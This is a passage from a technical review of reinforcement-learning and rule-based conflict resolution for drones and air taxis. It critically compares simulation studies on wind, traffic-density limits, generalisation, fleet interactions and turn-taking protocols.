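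Wind can cancel the effect of a speed advisory. In the same example, slowing from 20 to 18 m/s two minutes ahead opens a gap of 240 m. If the ownship has a 2 m/s tailwind and the intruder has only a crosswind, the ownship's speed over the ground returns to 20 m/s and the two aircraft arrive together. A policy that decides every few seconds can correct for this if its inputs include speed over the ground, but training in still air doesn't test whether it does.

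Developers can add disturbances such as wind and delays to simulated flights. *Resilient conflict detection and resolution for high-uncertainty constrained urban airspace operations* (Badea, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2025) adds random departure delays and a simple wind to the BlueSky simulator. The wind speeds up or slows down drones depending on the direction of the street below them. *General real-time three-dimensional multi-aircraft conflict resolution method* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy in a simulator with wind, mechanical errors and navigation errors.

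Training with disturbances such as lost communications, sensor defects and noisy positions appears to help. Fremond, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution*, compared policies trained this way with one trained in ideal conditions. The most resilient policy had a third as many critical safety violations when it met simulated aircraft that did not cooperate. It was somewhat weaker when none of the traffic cooperated and the aircraft also changed their intentions. The researchers also found that mixing drones with crewed aircraft in today's airspace remained hazardous, because a ground-based system that looks only a short time ahead leaves too little time to react.

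Flight trials test how well the simulator matches real flight. Fremond, Xu and Inalhan's *Application of an autonomous multi-agent system using Proximal Policy Optimisation* describes an earlier learned solver that was part of AMU-LED, a large urban air mobility demonstration project. A demonstration can show that advisories arrive late or that aircraft respond slowly, and developers can add the measured delays to the simulator. But a demonstration involves far too few encounters to measure how often a rare failure occurs.

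### NASA's two-drone experiment

The 2025 NASA memorandum describes the whole process on a small scale. Yarramreddy and colleagues generated 150 flight plans, each with two drones modelled on the DJI Phantom 4. The ownship always flies north. The intruder comes from the right at the same height, and the two would meet after 200 seconds if neither manoeuvred. When an intruder comes from the left, the program mirrors the encounter, applies the policy and mirrors the resulting action back, which halves the number of situations the policy has to learn.

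The policy changes heading, not speed. Its network estimates the total future reward for each possible heading, and in use the drone takes the heading with the highest estimate. During training, the program moves the estimate for the heading it tried towards a target:

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{slow}}\big(s',\,\arg\max_{a}Q(s',a)\big).$$

Here *r* is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and *s′* is the next situation. *Q* is the network in training, and *Q*<sub>slow</sub> is a copy that moves 1% of the way toward *Q* at each time step. One network selects the best next heading and the other estimates its value. This method, called double Q-learning, is used because a single network doing both tends to overestimate the value of the headings it selects. At first, every heading is random. The random share falls steadily to a quarter and stays there, so the policy keeps trying alternatives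 until the end of training.

The drone receives a small reward for progress towards its destination and a small penalty for energy used. When the encounter ends, it receives 0.75, minus 0.5 if less than a minute remained before the conflict and minus a penalty for extra energy. A collision also ends the encounter, but the formula as printed has no separate term for it, so a drone that collided would still receive 0.25 before the energy penalty. This is less than it would receive for resolving the conflict in time, so training still favours resolving conflicts early enough, but the penalty for a collision is no larger than the penalty for a late escape.

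The team trained the policy on the 150 plans for 50 epochs and tested it after each epoch on the same 100 validation plans, which it had not trained on. The share of conflicts it resolved rose early and stayed high. The closest distance between the drones grew, and the policy resolved conflicts with well over a minute to spare. In one encounter from the last epoch, the ownship turned 35 degrees left, then 57 degrees right, then 22 degrees left, which returned it to its original heading. The results were still fluctuating after 50 epochs, and the team wrote that the policy had not converged and needed more training. They were testing whether the simulator and the learning program worked together, and had not yet tuned the inputs, actions or reward.

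The policy has not seen the validation plans before, but they closely resemble its training plans. According to the memorandum, the generator mainly varies the angle between the routes. The 150 training plans are spread over 140 degrees, or roughly one per degree, so most validation encounters are within a degree of one the policy has practised. Success on them shows that the policy did not merely memorise individual plans. A faster intruder, an intruder that turns, or a third drone would be a much harder test.

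One of the network's inputs, the time since the simulation began, could cause trouble outside the simulator. The network also receives the time left before the conflict. In training, every encounter starts 200 seconds before the conflict, so the two numbers always add up to about 200 until the drone manoeuvres. On a real flight, the first conflict might come after ten minutes, and the network would receive a combination it had never trained on. Restarting the clock at each encounter, or removing the elapsed time from the inputs, would avoid the problem.

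### New routes

In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, Aziz and Wei tried to train a speed policy that would work on routes it had never flown. They gave each aircraft the distance and bearing of every intruder relative to itself, and the rate at which the intruder was approaching or moving sideways. An encounter therefore produces the same inputs regardless of its location on the map or the direction of the routes. During training, the simulator repeatedly redrew two routes, which could cross at any angle, inside a circle with a radius of 30 nautical miles (56 km). The policy trained on about 75 days of simulated traffic.

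The researchers then ran 1,000 test episodes in BlueSky, with an NMAC distance of 500 feet (152 m) and a separation minimum of 5 nautical miles (9.3 km). The smallest of their three networks, which they judged the best, had these averages per episode:

| Route layout | NMACs | Time below the separation minimum, summed over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two crossing routes, as in training | 0.005 | 1,016 s |
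| Three routes that merge | 0.001 | 30 s |
| Three routes that merge, then a crossing | 0.000 | 97 s |
| Random routes, each with one bend | 0.003 | 1,569 s |

The policy did better on both new merge layouts than on the training layout, which is good evidence that it had not just memorised two-route crossings. But the merge layouts were also easier. All their aircraft had a target speed of 110 knots, whereas the training traffic mixed slow and fast aircraft. Some of the training routes also met almost head-on, creating conflicts that a change of speed cannot resolve. City traffic would not always be easier than the traffic the policy was trained on.

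On the random routes, aircraft spent 50% longer below the separation minimum than in training, even though there were at most ten of them instead of 20. With seven or more in the air at once, the time below the minimum rose to 3,626 seconds per episode. The policy could not have prevented some of this, because aircraft could enter 60 seconds apart. At 110 knots, that puts two aircraft on the same route less than 2 nautical miles apart, already well inside the minimum.

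The NMAC count for the random routes is probably too low. Some of the random layouts have no solution unless every aircraft hovers, so the researchers let the simulator remove an aircraft that had lost separation and could slow to a stop. A real aircraft that stopped in mid-air would remain an obstacle, so the count misses any later encounters with it, as with the deleted drones over Frisco.

Familiar routes can be more dangerous for a policy than unfamiliar ones. Aziz and Wei tested an older attention network for comparison. With 11 or more aircraft in the sector, it had 0.337 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per episode on its training layout, compared with 0.014 and 0.023 on the two merge layouts, which it had not trained on. The difficulty of the traffic mattered more than whether the network had trained on the routes.

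In the AAM-Gym experiment, a new schedule alone caused a large drop in performance. Brittain and colleagues trained three policies in BlueSky on the single New York schedule, with aircraft that performed like a Eurocopter EC135 helicopter and an NMAC distance of 150 m. They then tested the policies on a second schedule of 678 aircraft over five hours. They measured the *risk ratio*, the number of NMACs with the policy divided by the number without it. A ratio of 0.01 means the policy prevented 99% of NMACs, and a ratio of 1 means it did not reduce them.

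| Policy | Training schedule | New schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Attention network, with separate layers for actions and values | 0.011 | 0.488 |
| Attention network with shared layers | 0.244 | 0.593 |
| Double Q-learning | 0.471 | 0.569 |

The best policy prevented 99% of NMACs on the training schedule but 51% on the new one. Density is unlikely to explain the drop, because the new schedule averaged about 2.3 aircraft per minute and the training schedule had four. The policy had trained repeatedly on one sequence of flights and had probably learned advisories that suited it. The second and third policies also changed places on the new schedule, so a developer choosing between them by their training results would have picked the worse one. The researchers suggest longer training or a more complex training scenario. The transformer results favour more variety, but the two experiments differ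 in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

Fremond, Xu and Inalhan (2025), in *Adaptive Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Solver for Tactical Conflict Resolution*, examined transfer more systematically. They built eight cases of different difficulty, with one or more intersections and with or without shared routes, and a ninth covering every configuration they considered possible in cruise. They trained separate models and tested them on one another's cases, which can show how well training on one kind of traffic carries over to another. They conclude that their solver, which runs on the ground, adapts to urban cruise traffic. It can assign flight levels as well as speeds, which gives it a way to resolve encounters that speed changes alone cannot. A policy limited to speed advisories would therefore need its own cross-tests.

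### Heavier traffic

In *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2024), Chen, Evans, Brittain and Wei measured how much traffic a learned speed policy could handle. They simulated air taxis in BlueSky on three routes of 5.5 to 9 km. Two routes merge, and the third crosses the merged stream. The aircraft flew at 10 to 70 knots and received an advisory every four seconds. The study counted an approach within 150 m as an NMAC.

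How well the policy trained depended on traffic density. When at most six aircraft could pass each bottleneck in 200 seconds, the policy settled after about 30,000 episodes. With a limit of eight, it had still not settled after as many as 120,000. With no limit, it never learned to avoid near mid-air collisions. The researchers warn that very dense traffic can teach a policy to hold every aircraft in the air, or even to collide early to avoid later penalties.

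*Demand-capacity balancing*, a strategic method that holds flights on the ground, controlled the density. A planner divides time at each merge or crossing into 200-second windows and allows a fixed number of aircraft in each. Suppose the limit is three, and three aircraft already have places in the window from 200 to 400 seconds from now. If a new flight would reach the merge in 350 seconds, the planner delays its take-off by 50 seconds so that it arrives when the next window opens.

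For many flights at once, the planner looks for departure times *R* that add as little delay as possible to the scheduled times *S*:

$$\min\sum_f (R_f-S_f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_f\ge S_f,\qquad \#\{f:\ B_n\le R_f+T_{f,i}<B_n+200\}\le C_i.$$

*T* is the expected flying time from departure to bottleneck *i*, *B* is the start of window *n*, and *C* is the number of aircraft allowed. # is the number of flights that meet the condition. Departures from the same site must also be a minimum time apart.

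The researchers chose a policy that had trained with ten aircraft per window and tested it at other limits, using heavy demand of one flight every 30 seconds on each route. They aimed for no more than 0.94 collisions per 100,000 flight hours, a US government target for general aviation. Actual collisions were too rare to count, so they estimated them from NMACs:

| Aircraft allowed per 200 s | Estimated collisions per 100,000 flight hours, learned policy | The same, no tactical control |
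|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00 | 56.89 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 84.32 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 122.14 |
| 8 | 3.70 | 112.65 |
| 9 | 23.88 | 145.36 |
| 11 | 32.39 | 155.52 |

The policy met the target with up to seven aircraft per window. With nine, the estimate was 36 times as high. The researchers attribute the small dip between five and seven to chance, since they ran only 30 simulations for each limit, but the jump from seven to nine is much too large to be explained that way. The policy had trained with ten aircraft per window, so training at that density did not make it safe there. Developers have to find the limit by testing the finished policy because they cannot infer it from the training plan.

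With the learned policy, limiting traffic to seven aircraft per window delayed take-off by 158 seconds on average. With no tactical control, only a limit of one aircraft met the target, and the average delay was almost 43 minutes. A hand-written controller could handle four, with a delay of about eight minutes. The learned policy therefore improved efficiency, provided the planner kept traffic to a level the policy could handle.

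The limit also helped when traffic was light. With one flight every two minutes on each route, an average of about five aircraft reach the crossing every 200 seconds, already below the limit of seven. Yet the limit cut estimated collisions from 30.85 to 0.51 and added only about 16 seconds to the average wait on the ground. Most of that benefit must have come from breaking up bunches of aircraft. A limit on average density would therefore be a poor safeguard, because aircraft can bunch dangerously even when traffic is light on average.

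The collision estimates depend heavily on the assumed benefit of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the simulations did not include. The researchers multiplied the number of NMACs by 0.005, the estimated chance that an NMAC becomes a collision, and by another 0.005 to allow for ACAS X, so each estimated collision represents about 40,000 NMACs. This formula implies that the policy that met the target had an NMAC about every four flight hours. Without the allowance for ACAS X, the estimate at seven aircraft per window would be 132 collisions per 100,000 flight hours, or 140 times the target. The claim that seven aircraft are safe therefore depends on this allowance, although the comparison between traffic levels does not.

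### Does limiting the traffic solve the problem?

A traffic limit replaces the vague requirement that traffic resemble the training data with a number that a planner can enforce. Regulators call the stated conditions in which a system is approved to work its operational design domain, and a traffic limit per window could be one of those conditions. The strategic layer would then have to enforce the limit, because the policy performs worst in traffic that exceeds it.

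The planner can fail because it assumes that each aircraft will fly at its expected speed, while the tactical layer issues speed advisories that change arrival times. In the simulations with seven aircraft per window, these advisories delayed aircraft by 31 seconds on average. If planned arrivals are spread evenly over a 200-second window, a 31-second delay pushes about 15% of aircraft into the next window, which may already be full. The measured results include this effect, but only for two bottlenecks a few kilometres apart. Chen, Evans and colleagues expect the errors to build up in larger networks and suggest that the planner use a range of arrival times.

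Late departures cause the same problem on a larger scale. In *Evaluating the Synergy of Conflict Detection and Resolution Services*, Badea, Vidosavljevic and colleagues found that wind and delay severely weakened strategic planning over a simulated city and that tactical control made up for only part of the loss. In a follow-up, Badea, Ellerbroek and colleagues asked whether a less exact plan would be more robust. They simulated DJI Matrice 600 drones above the one-way streets of central Vienna, with 120 departures per minute and a separation minimum of 32 m. Their 660 BlueSky scenarios contained more than 7 million flights.

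One planner gave every drone a route and an exact time for each waypoint. The other limited how many drones could pass through an intersection in a window of 5, 10 or 20 seconds and sent some along other streets or at other heights. Its windows overlapped so that one drone could not arrive at the end of a window just before another arrived at the start of the next. Hand-written tactical rules with a ten-second lookahead handled the remaining conflicts.

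The exact plan worked well in wind because drones could adjust their speed to stay on schedule. It did much worse when 30% of flights could leave late, because late drones sped up to get back on schedule and ran into conflicts the plan did not account for. The traffic limits were more robust. With 20-second windows, there were fewer conflicts and losses of separation than with the exact plan, but flights took about 20 seconds (5%) longer. The best combination paired this limit with a tactical rule that used the street map to work out where drones might meet and stopped one of them shortly before the intersection.

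These results support using the planner to prevent crowding, which doesn't require knowing each drone's exact arrival time, and the tactical controller to handle the few aircraft that still meet. The evidence is indirect for learned policies because all the tactical controllers in the Vienna simulations were hand-written. Unlike a fixed rule to stop before an intersection, a learned policy may behave differently when late departures create traffic patterns that were missing from its training. The simulations also had only one type of drone, evenly spread demand, and no sensor errors or communication delays.

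Even in simulation, the planner could not always keep traffic within the limit. In one batch of flights with 20-second windows, its plan still exceeded the limit at one point after 30 minutes of computing. The researchers had designed the planner to accept small excesses and expected the tactical layer to absorb them. That is reasonable if the tactical layer is a simple stopping rule, but it would be riskier with a policy like the one in the air taxi study, for which one aircraft too many per window raised the estimated collision rate more than fivefold.

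Holding aircraft on the ground cannot prevent every breach of the density limit, because some breaches arise among aircraft already in flight. If a storm closes a landing site, for example, the aircraft heading there have to divert and may all go to the same alternative. An operator would therefore need to monitor traffic in flight and plan for breaches, such as by having some aircraft land early. Developers could also train and test the policy at densities well above the limit, so that a breach does not put it in a completely new situation.

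A limit on the number of aircraft cannot cover every kind of unfamiliar traffic. Drones from two companies may meet at a quiet crossing, well within the limit, with policies that have never trained together. The results of Sharifi and colleagues suggest that the pairing of policies affects safety, since a learned fleet interacted more safely with a rule-based fleet than with another learned one. A planner that only counts aircraft would treat both pairings the same.

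## Do learned policies keep aircraft apart better than fixed rules?

A learned policy takes far more work to test than a short list of rules, so it is worth using only if it keeps aircraft apart more safely or with less delay. In the most detailed comparison so far, over Frisco, fleets with learned policies had fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than fleets with rules, but the flights with learned policies took 23% to 49% longer. Other comparisons used weaker rules or only a few conflicts. Some methods without learning also look promising, although their developers have not tested them against a learned policy.

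### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison should give both controllers the same flight plans, the same information about other aircraft, and the same limits on speed and acceleration. A rule that accounts only for aircraft on the same route cannot prepare for a crossing, so its failures at crossings are not evidence against rules in general. This weakness affects one of the best results for learned policies. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* found that a learned policy could safely handle seven aircraft per window, while a hand-written controller could safely handle only four. Sharifi and colleagues argue that rules can do better than this controller. Their own version also accounts for aircraft on merging and crossing routes, distances to the next waypoint, and the nearest aircraft behind.

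The fixed rule also needs tuning, because training adjusts thousands of the learned policy's parameters to suit the traffic, while the rule has only a few distances chosen by hand. Researchers should tune those distances on the training traffic and then test both controllers on new traffic.

Safety, delay and the number of advisories need separate measures, because a controller can usually improve one by making another worse. Developers can make almost any rule more cautious by enlarging its safety distance, so the most informative test compares near mid-air collisions (NMACs) at the same average delay. Comparing scores on the training reward is a poor substitute for this test, because only the learned policy was trained to maximise that reward.

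Some studies do not compare learned policies with a fixed rule. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* compares its networks with an older attention network. This comparison helps a designer choose between networks but does not show whether any of them is better than a fixed rule.

### A rule-based controller in full

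*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (Sharifi, Zongo and Wei, 2026) sets out a complete rule for delivery drones. The rule selects from the same three actions as the learned policies, depending on whether the drone is near its next waypoint, which may be a merge or a crossing.

| Distance to next waypoint | Situation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| More than the safety distance | No intruder within the safety distance | Accelerate if below the desired speed, otherwise hold |
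| More than the safety distance | Intruder ahead, within the safety distance | Slow down |
| More than the safety distance | Intruder behind, within the safety distance | Accelerate |
| Safety distance or less | Intruder ahead, on the same route or another | Slow down |
| Safety distance or less | Intruder ahead, within the collision distance | The faster drone accelerates and the slower one slows down; at equal speeds, the ownship picks at random and the intruder does the opposite |
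| Safety distance or less | No intruder ahead within the safety distance | Accelerate |

If the chosen action would take the drone past its minimum or maximum speed, it holds its speed instead.

Suppose the safety distance is 500 m and one drone follows another 400 m behind, both at 20 m/s and far from the next waypoint. Each can change speed by 1.71 m/s² and decides every three seconds. The rule slows the follower and speeds up the leader until they are more than 500 m apart. After three advisories each, or nine seconds, the gap is 539 m, the leader is flying at 35 m/s and the follower at less than 5 m/s. If the follower had slowed down once and then held its speed, the gap would have reached 500 m in about 21 seconds with much smaller speed changes. The rule changes the speeds more than necessary because it checks only whether an intruder is inside the safety distance, not whether the gap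 is already growing.

The rule has other problems. If a drone obeys the first line that applies, it will never use the one about the collision distance, because any intruder that close and ahead has already triggered "slow down". The random tie-break also works only if the intruder is told to do the opposite, which is easy in a simulator but would require a data link and an agreed procedure between rival companies. The paper gives no values for the two distances, so another team could not reproduce the rule exactly. Still, an engineer can find these faults in a few minutes by reading the rule, and nobody can find the equivalent faults in a neural network by reading its weights.

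### Teaching the rule to a language model

The researchers wrote this rule to produce training data for a large language model. They simulated 20 to 30 drones at a time over Frisco in BlueSky and collected more than 38,000 situations in under ten minutes. A program described each situation in English, and the rule supplied the correct action. The team then adapted Alibaba's small Qwen-Math-7B model in two ways. *Supervised fine-tuning* trained it to copy the rule's answers. *Group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, had it write four answers to each description and made the better-scoring ones more likely.

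On new descriptions, the unmodified model chose the same action as the rule 27% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among three actions. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 88% and GRPO to 53%.

The team then had the models control ten drones in simulated traffic, while the rule controlled the others. They ran ten episodes on each of three route layouts. The NMAC counts include only encounters involving a drone controlled by the language model. The paper does not state the distance that defines an NMAC.

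| Model | NMACs per episode, range over three layouts | Its drones that finished without an NMAC |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.4 to 4.0 | 5% to 20% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.0 to 1.9 | 52% to 77% |
| GRPO | 1.7 to 3.0 | 27% to 57% |

Even the best model therefore lost between a quarter and a half of its drones to NMACs. An accuracy of 88% is too low when a drone makes a decision every three seconds. A 5.7-minute flight involves about 114 decisions, so the drone would depart from the rule about 14 times. Each departure can also lead to a situation that was rare in the training data, because every drone in that data followed the rule.

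The researchers left comparisons with rule-based and reinforcement learning methods to future work, so it is unclear how well the rule would have done on these layouts. A model that copies a rule inherits its weaknesses and adds errors of its own, so it would need some other advantage. Explaining its decisions could be one, but the team limited replies to ten tokens (short pieces of text) to save time, which is enough to state an action but not to explain it.

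Speed is another obstacle. The model took about 0.2 seconds per drone, and the total time grew in proportion to the number of drones, so one computer serving 15 drones would use up a three-second interval. Newer language models are much more capable, but a larger model would usually take longer to answer.

### Learned and rule-based fleets over Frisco

The two-fleet study by Sharifi and colleagues is a better test of learned policies against fixed rules. It compares the Frisco policies with an improved rule with nearly the same features as the one above, in the same BlueSky traffic and with the same NMAC distance of 100 m. Company A always had the stronger, Wing-type drone. Company B had either the weaker, Amazon-type drone or the same drone as A. When only one company used a learned policy, it was always A, which trained its policy against B's fixed rule.

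| Company A + company B | NMACs per episode | Drones that finished safely, out of 20 | Average flight time, A and B (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B has the weaker drone* | | | |
| Rule + rule | 0.77 | 18.53 | 5.88 and 7.13 |
| Learned + learned | 0.22 | 19.55 | 7.23 and 8.94 |
| Learned + rule | 0.006 | 19.98 | 6.58 and 7.60 |
| *Both have the stronger drone* | | | |
| Rule + rule | 0.53 | 19.42 | 5.05 and 5.05 |
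| Learned + learned | 0.30 | 19.79 | 7.42 and 7.54 |
| Learned + rule | 0.14 | 19.90 | 5.46 and 5.02 |

With different drones, two learned policies had 71% fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than two rules, or one per 91 flights instead of one per 26. With identical drones, the reduction was 43%. The rule received information about the nearest drone behind, which the learned policies did not, so a lack of information does not explain its worse result. However, the learned policies were trained on these four routes, and the paper does not report tuning the rule to them.

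The learned policies were also slower. Their flights took 23% to 25% longer than under the rule with different drones, and 47% to 49% longer with identical drones. The researchers nevertheless call the learned pair more efficient because it earned a higher reward, but that reward hardly counts delay. With different drones, the learned policies made company A's flights 81 seconds longer, which lowered the reward by 0.0027. A single three-second step at 300 m from another drone lowers it by 0.05. An operator with customers waiting would probably give delay more weight.

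Some of the safety gain may come from flying slower. The identical drones averaged 34 m/s under the rule and 23 m/s under the learned policies, and the lower speed gave them more time to react within the same sensing range. To tell how much of the improvement required learning, someone would need to repeat the comparison with the rule's desired speed lowered until the flight times match.

Most of the gain came from encounters within a single fleet. With identical drones, NMACs between drones of the same company fell from 0.23 per episode under the rule to 0.04 under the learned policies. Those between the two companies fell only from 0.30 to 0.26. Each policy was good at flying among copies of itself but only slightly better than the rule at dealing with the other company's policy.

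The published figures are also inconsistent. Each NMAC removes two drones, so 0.53 NMACs per episode should leave about 18.9 of the 20, but the paper's table gives 19.42. The other results for identical drones are off in the same direction, perhaps because those runs counted each NMAC twice. The ranking within each group is the same on either measure, but comparisons between the groups are unreliable. According to the text, most of the remaining NMACs occur at the merges, but in the table, all of those for the learned pair with different drones occur at the crossing. A developer would need to find out which is right before fixing the policy.

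### Who gives way?

The researchers also asked whether the learned policies treat both companies fairly once training has settled. They scored fairness by comparing the companies' average flight times:

$$F=100\left(1-\frac{|T_A-T_B|}{\max(T_A,T_B)}\right).$$

The learned pair with different drones scored 80.8%, where 100% means equal flight times, because company B's flights took 24% longer. The researchers conclude that the behaviour the pair settled into favours the better-equipped fleet. This is plausibly because a drone reacts only to intruders that will reach the next merge or crossing first, so the later drone gives way, and the weaker drone is more often the later one.

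But this score doesn't distinguish unfair treatment from a lower top speed. In an empty sky, the stronger drone would cover the 10.33 km route in 3.8 minutes at top speed and the weaker one in 5.7 minutes, which would give a score of 67%. In traffic, both companies took a little over three minutes longer than that, and company A's delay was slightly larger. The two rule-based fleets scored 82.4%, almost the same as the learned pair. A better measure would compare each drone's flight time with the time it would need on its own.

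The mixed runs with identical drones are better evidence of unequal treatment. When both companies used the rule, their flights took 5.05 minutes. When company A switched to a learned policy, NMACs fell from 0.53 to 0.14 per episode, which made both companies' flights safer. However, A's flights took about 25 seconds longer, while B's took about the same time as before.

This is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Company B has little reason to give up its rule, and company A has a reason to make its next policy give way less often. If both act on those incentives, two drones could arrive at a merge and neither would slow down.

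The mixed fleets also had the fewest NMACs, and their flights were shorter than those of two learned fleets. This is probably because B's rule stayed the same throughout training, so A's policy could adapt to predictable behavior. Researchers could check this by freezing one learned policy and training the other against it. They would also need to swap the companies, because the learned policy never flew the weaker drone against a rule.

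A learned policy does not necessarily work well alongside a fixed rule, as the language-model study shows. On one layout, the GRPO model averaged 0.6 NMACs per episode between its own drones and 1.7 between its drones and those that followed the rule. The model had been trained on separate descriptions, never in moving traffic. More drones followed the rule than used the model, which accounts for some of the difference.

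An NMAC rate therefore depends on the combination of policies and aircraft, and a company cannot establish it by testing only its own fleet. Five operators with their own policies would form ten pairs, and a software update by any one operator would affect four of them. A shared rule for who gives way would reduce the testing needed, even if each company kept its own policy for everything else.

### SkyGrid's New York simulation

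*The Case for Modular CDR*, a blog post by the company SkyGrid about conflict detection and resolution, compares two tactical modules in simulated air taxi traffic over New York, one that follows rules and one trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning. SkyGrid left the rest of the system unchanged. A strategic planner changes departure times and routes, and the tactical module then adjusts speeds or heights. The network has six corridors and four landing sites, at the locations of JFK, LaGuardia, Teterboro and Newark airports.

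The post summarises a technical paper, *Learning-based Hierarchical Framework for Strategic and Tactical Planning*, and describes three cases:

- Eight aircraft compete for a landing site and a corridor that can each handle three. The strategic planner removes all 52 capacity violations before departure, with two delays and one change of route.
- Aircraft converge in flight. With four speed advisories, they stay about 2,000 m apart. A simpler system that does not forecast conflicts issues six advisories and keeps them about 1,000 m apart. With no intervention, they pass at 190 m, which SkyGrid counts as a loss of well clear.
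- A corridor closes unexpectedly. The strategic planner sends traffic around it, and the tactical module resolves the resulting conflicts with two speed changes.

SkyGrid reports that the learned and rule-based modules achieved the same safety outcome, and that the learned module issued 16.7% fewer advisories. The post does not give the counts, but 16.7% is one sixth, and the second and third cases involved six speed advisories in total, so the difference may be a single advisory. The first case is weak evidence about the tactical modules because the strategic planner handled most of the separation. Three hand-picked cases are enough to show that the modules are interchangeable, but too few to compare their safety, because both could have perfect records in these cases and very different failure rates over a year of flying.

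The company also describes the rule-based module as deterministic and easier to certify. A frozen network that always takes its highest-rated action is deterministic too, so the main advantage of a rule is that people can read it and work out what it will do in situations they have not simulated.

SkyGrid sells traffic-management software, so it has an interest in showing that its modular design works. Its product page, *Strata Traffic Management*, advertises "rules-based, cooperative separation at scale" and does not mention a learned controller.

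### Taking turns at a crossing

Some conflicts may need neither a trained policy nor an elaborate rule. *Separation Assurance in Urban Air Mobility Systems using Shared Scheduling Protocols* borrows methods that early computer networks and operating systems used for sharing a cable or a processor. An aircraft may enter an intersection if no aircraft from another route is moving through it. Otherwise it hovers outside and waits, while aircraft on the same route can go through together. The study tests three versions:

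- *Carrier sensing* comes from Ethernet. If aircraft from different routes enter at the same moment, they all stop, and each waits for a random time of between 4 and 400 seconds.
- *Shortest remaining time first* gives priority to the aircraft closest to the centre of the intersection.
- *Round robin* uses a central controller, which gives each route a turn of up to 400 seconds.

The researchers used BlueSky to simulate air taxis flying at up to 60 knots (31 m/s) on six routes with two intersections. They counted a loss of separation whenever two aircraft came within 150 m of each other. With 15 aircraft on each route and no protocol, there were 51 losses of separation per episode. All three protocols reduced the number to zero, even with 25 aircraft on each route. The longest flights took up to 15% more time with the first two protocols, and 60% more with round robin.

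The reasoning behind this result is easy to check. If every aircraft obeys, and each route's turn is long enough for its aircraft to get through, aircraft from two routes never move through the intersection at the same time. Learned policies have only test results to support them, with no such argument.

But the argument depends on generous assumptions. The study assumes that aircraft on the same route can keep themselves apart, and does not count conflicts between them. Over Frisco, keeping a safe gap after a merge is a large part of the problem. Aircraft must also be able to hover, which uses a lot of energy. With 25 aircraft on each route, aircraft spent 11% of their flight time hovering under the best protocol and 26% under round robin. An aircraft that hovers inside the intersection does not count as blocking it, so the argument does not guarantee that others will pass it at a safe distance.

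The guarantee no longer holds when some aircraft ignore the protocol, but most of the benefit remains. When 10% of aircraft ignored every instruction to wait, those that obeyed had 0.28 losses of separation per episode with carrier sensing, 2.98 with shortest remaining time first and 3.39 with round robin. When 40% ignored the instructions, the figures were 0.51, 6.36 and 9.98. Carrier sensing did best because an aircraft that meets an intruder inside the intersection stops and waits, whatever the intruder does. A city with several operators would need this robustness, and it would be useful to test learned policies the same way.

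### Simulating a manoeuvre before issuing it

A rule can also check its own advice. Agent Mallard, which Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe, is a rules-based system for airliners on fixed routes at cruising heights. It works in a repeating cycle:

1. Mallard plans the most efficient flight for each aircraft, as if there were no other traffic.
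2. It simulates up to an hour of traffic with these plans, including changes in wind, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of communication.
3. If two aircraft come too close, it tries a solution from a ranked list, such as moving both to parallel lanes, changing the height of one, or matching their speeds.
4. It simulates all the traffic again, because the solution may have created a new conflict with a third aircraft.
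5. If it finds a safe plan for everyone, it issues each instruction when the aircraft reach the right positions.

Mallard searches at most three solutions deep. Each conflict has five possible solutions, so it simulates at most 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 plans, although the first choice will often work. If no plan works, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied heights and alerts a human controller.

This approach would avoid the overreaction in the earlier example of two drones, because a simulation would show that one small speed change was enough. It also leaves a record of which conflict led to which instruction. But Mallard depends on the accuracy of its simulator, and Kent and colleagues warn that it may not handle dense clusters of aircraft. So far they have tested it on a few simple training scenarios and received encouraging comments on its logic from UK controllers, but they have published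 no safety figures.

Most of Mallard's listed solutions change an aircraft's lane or height, so for air taxis on fixed urban routes at a fixed height, it would be limited to speed control. Traffic at a crowded merge also changes within seconds, which leaves little time to simulate many alternatives.

### Is the gain worth the extra assurance work?

The Frisco results are good evidence that a learned policy can have fewer NMACs than a reasonable rule on routes it was trained on. They don't yet make a strong case for using one, because the flights were much slower and the learned pair still had an NMAC every 91 flights. The rule isn't ready for service either, because it had an NMAC every 26 flights, and being easy to certify doesn't make up for that.

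SkyGrid's learned module may have saved only one advisory, which would not justify much extra testing. Handling more traffic might justify it. In the air taxi simulations by Chen and colleagues, the learned policy met the safety target with over five minutes less ground delay per flight than the hand-written controller. For an air taxi service that sells short trips, that saving could justify a great deal of assurance work. But this comparison used the weak rule, so the most useful next experiment would be to repeat it with the improved rule from Frisco.

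For now, a developer would do better to start with a tuned rule, add turn-taking at crossings if the aircraft can hover, and measure how much traffic the combination can handle safely. If the planned service stays below that level, a learned policy adds assurance work for little benefit. If the service exceeds it, the operator would have to choose between limiting flights and paying to assure a learned policy, and could compare the costs directly.

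## What happens when position data are wrong, and can a runtime safeguard help?

The learned policies compared so far assume an accurate position for every aircraft in range. Real drones calculate their positions from satellite signals and broadcast the results, so one bad position affects the drone's own decisions and those of its neighbours. In urban canyons, signals that bounce off buildings cause position errors of 10 to 60 m, according to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026). Such an error would hardly matter to airliners flying 5 nautical miles apart, but drones typically need only 50 to 200 m between them, according to *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025).

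### How bad data hide a conflict

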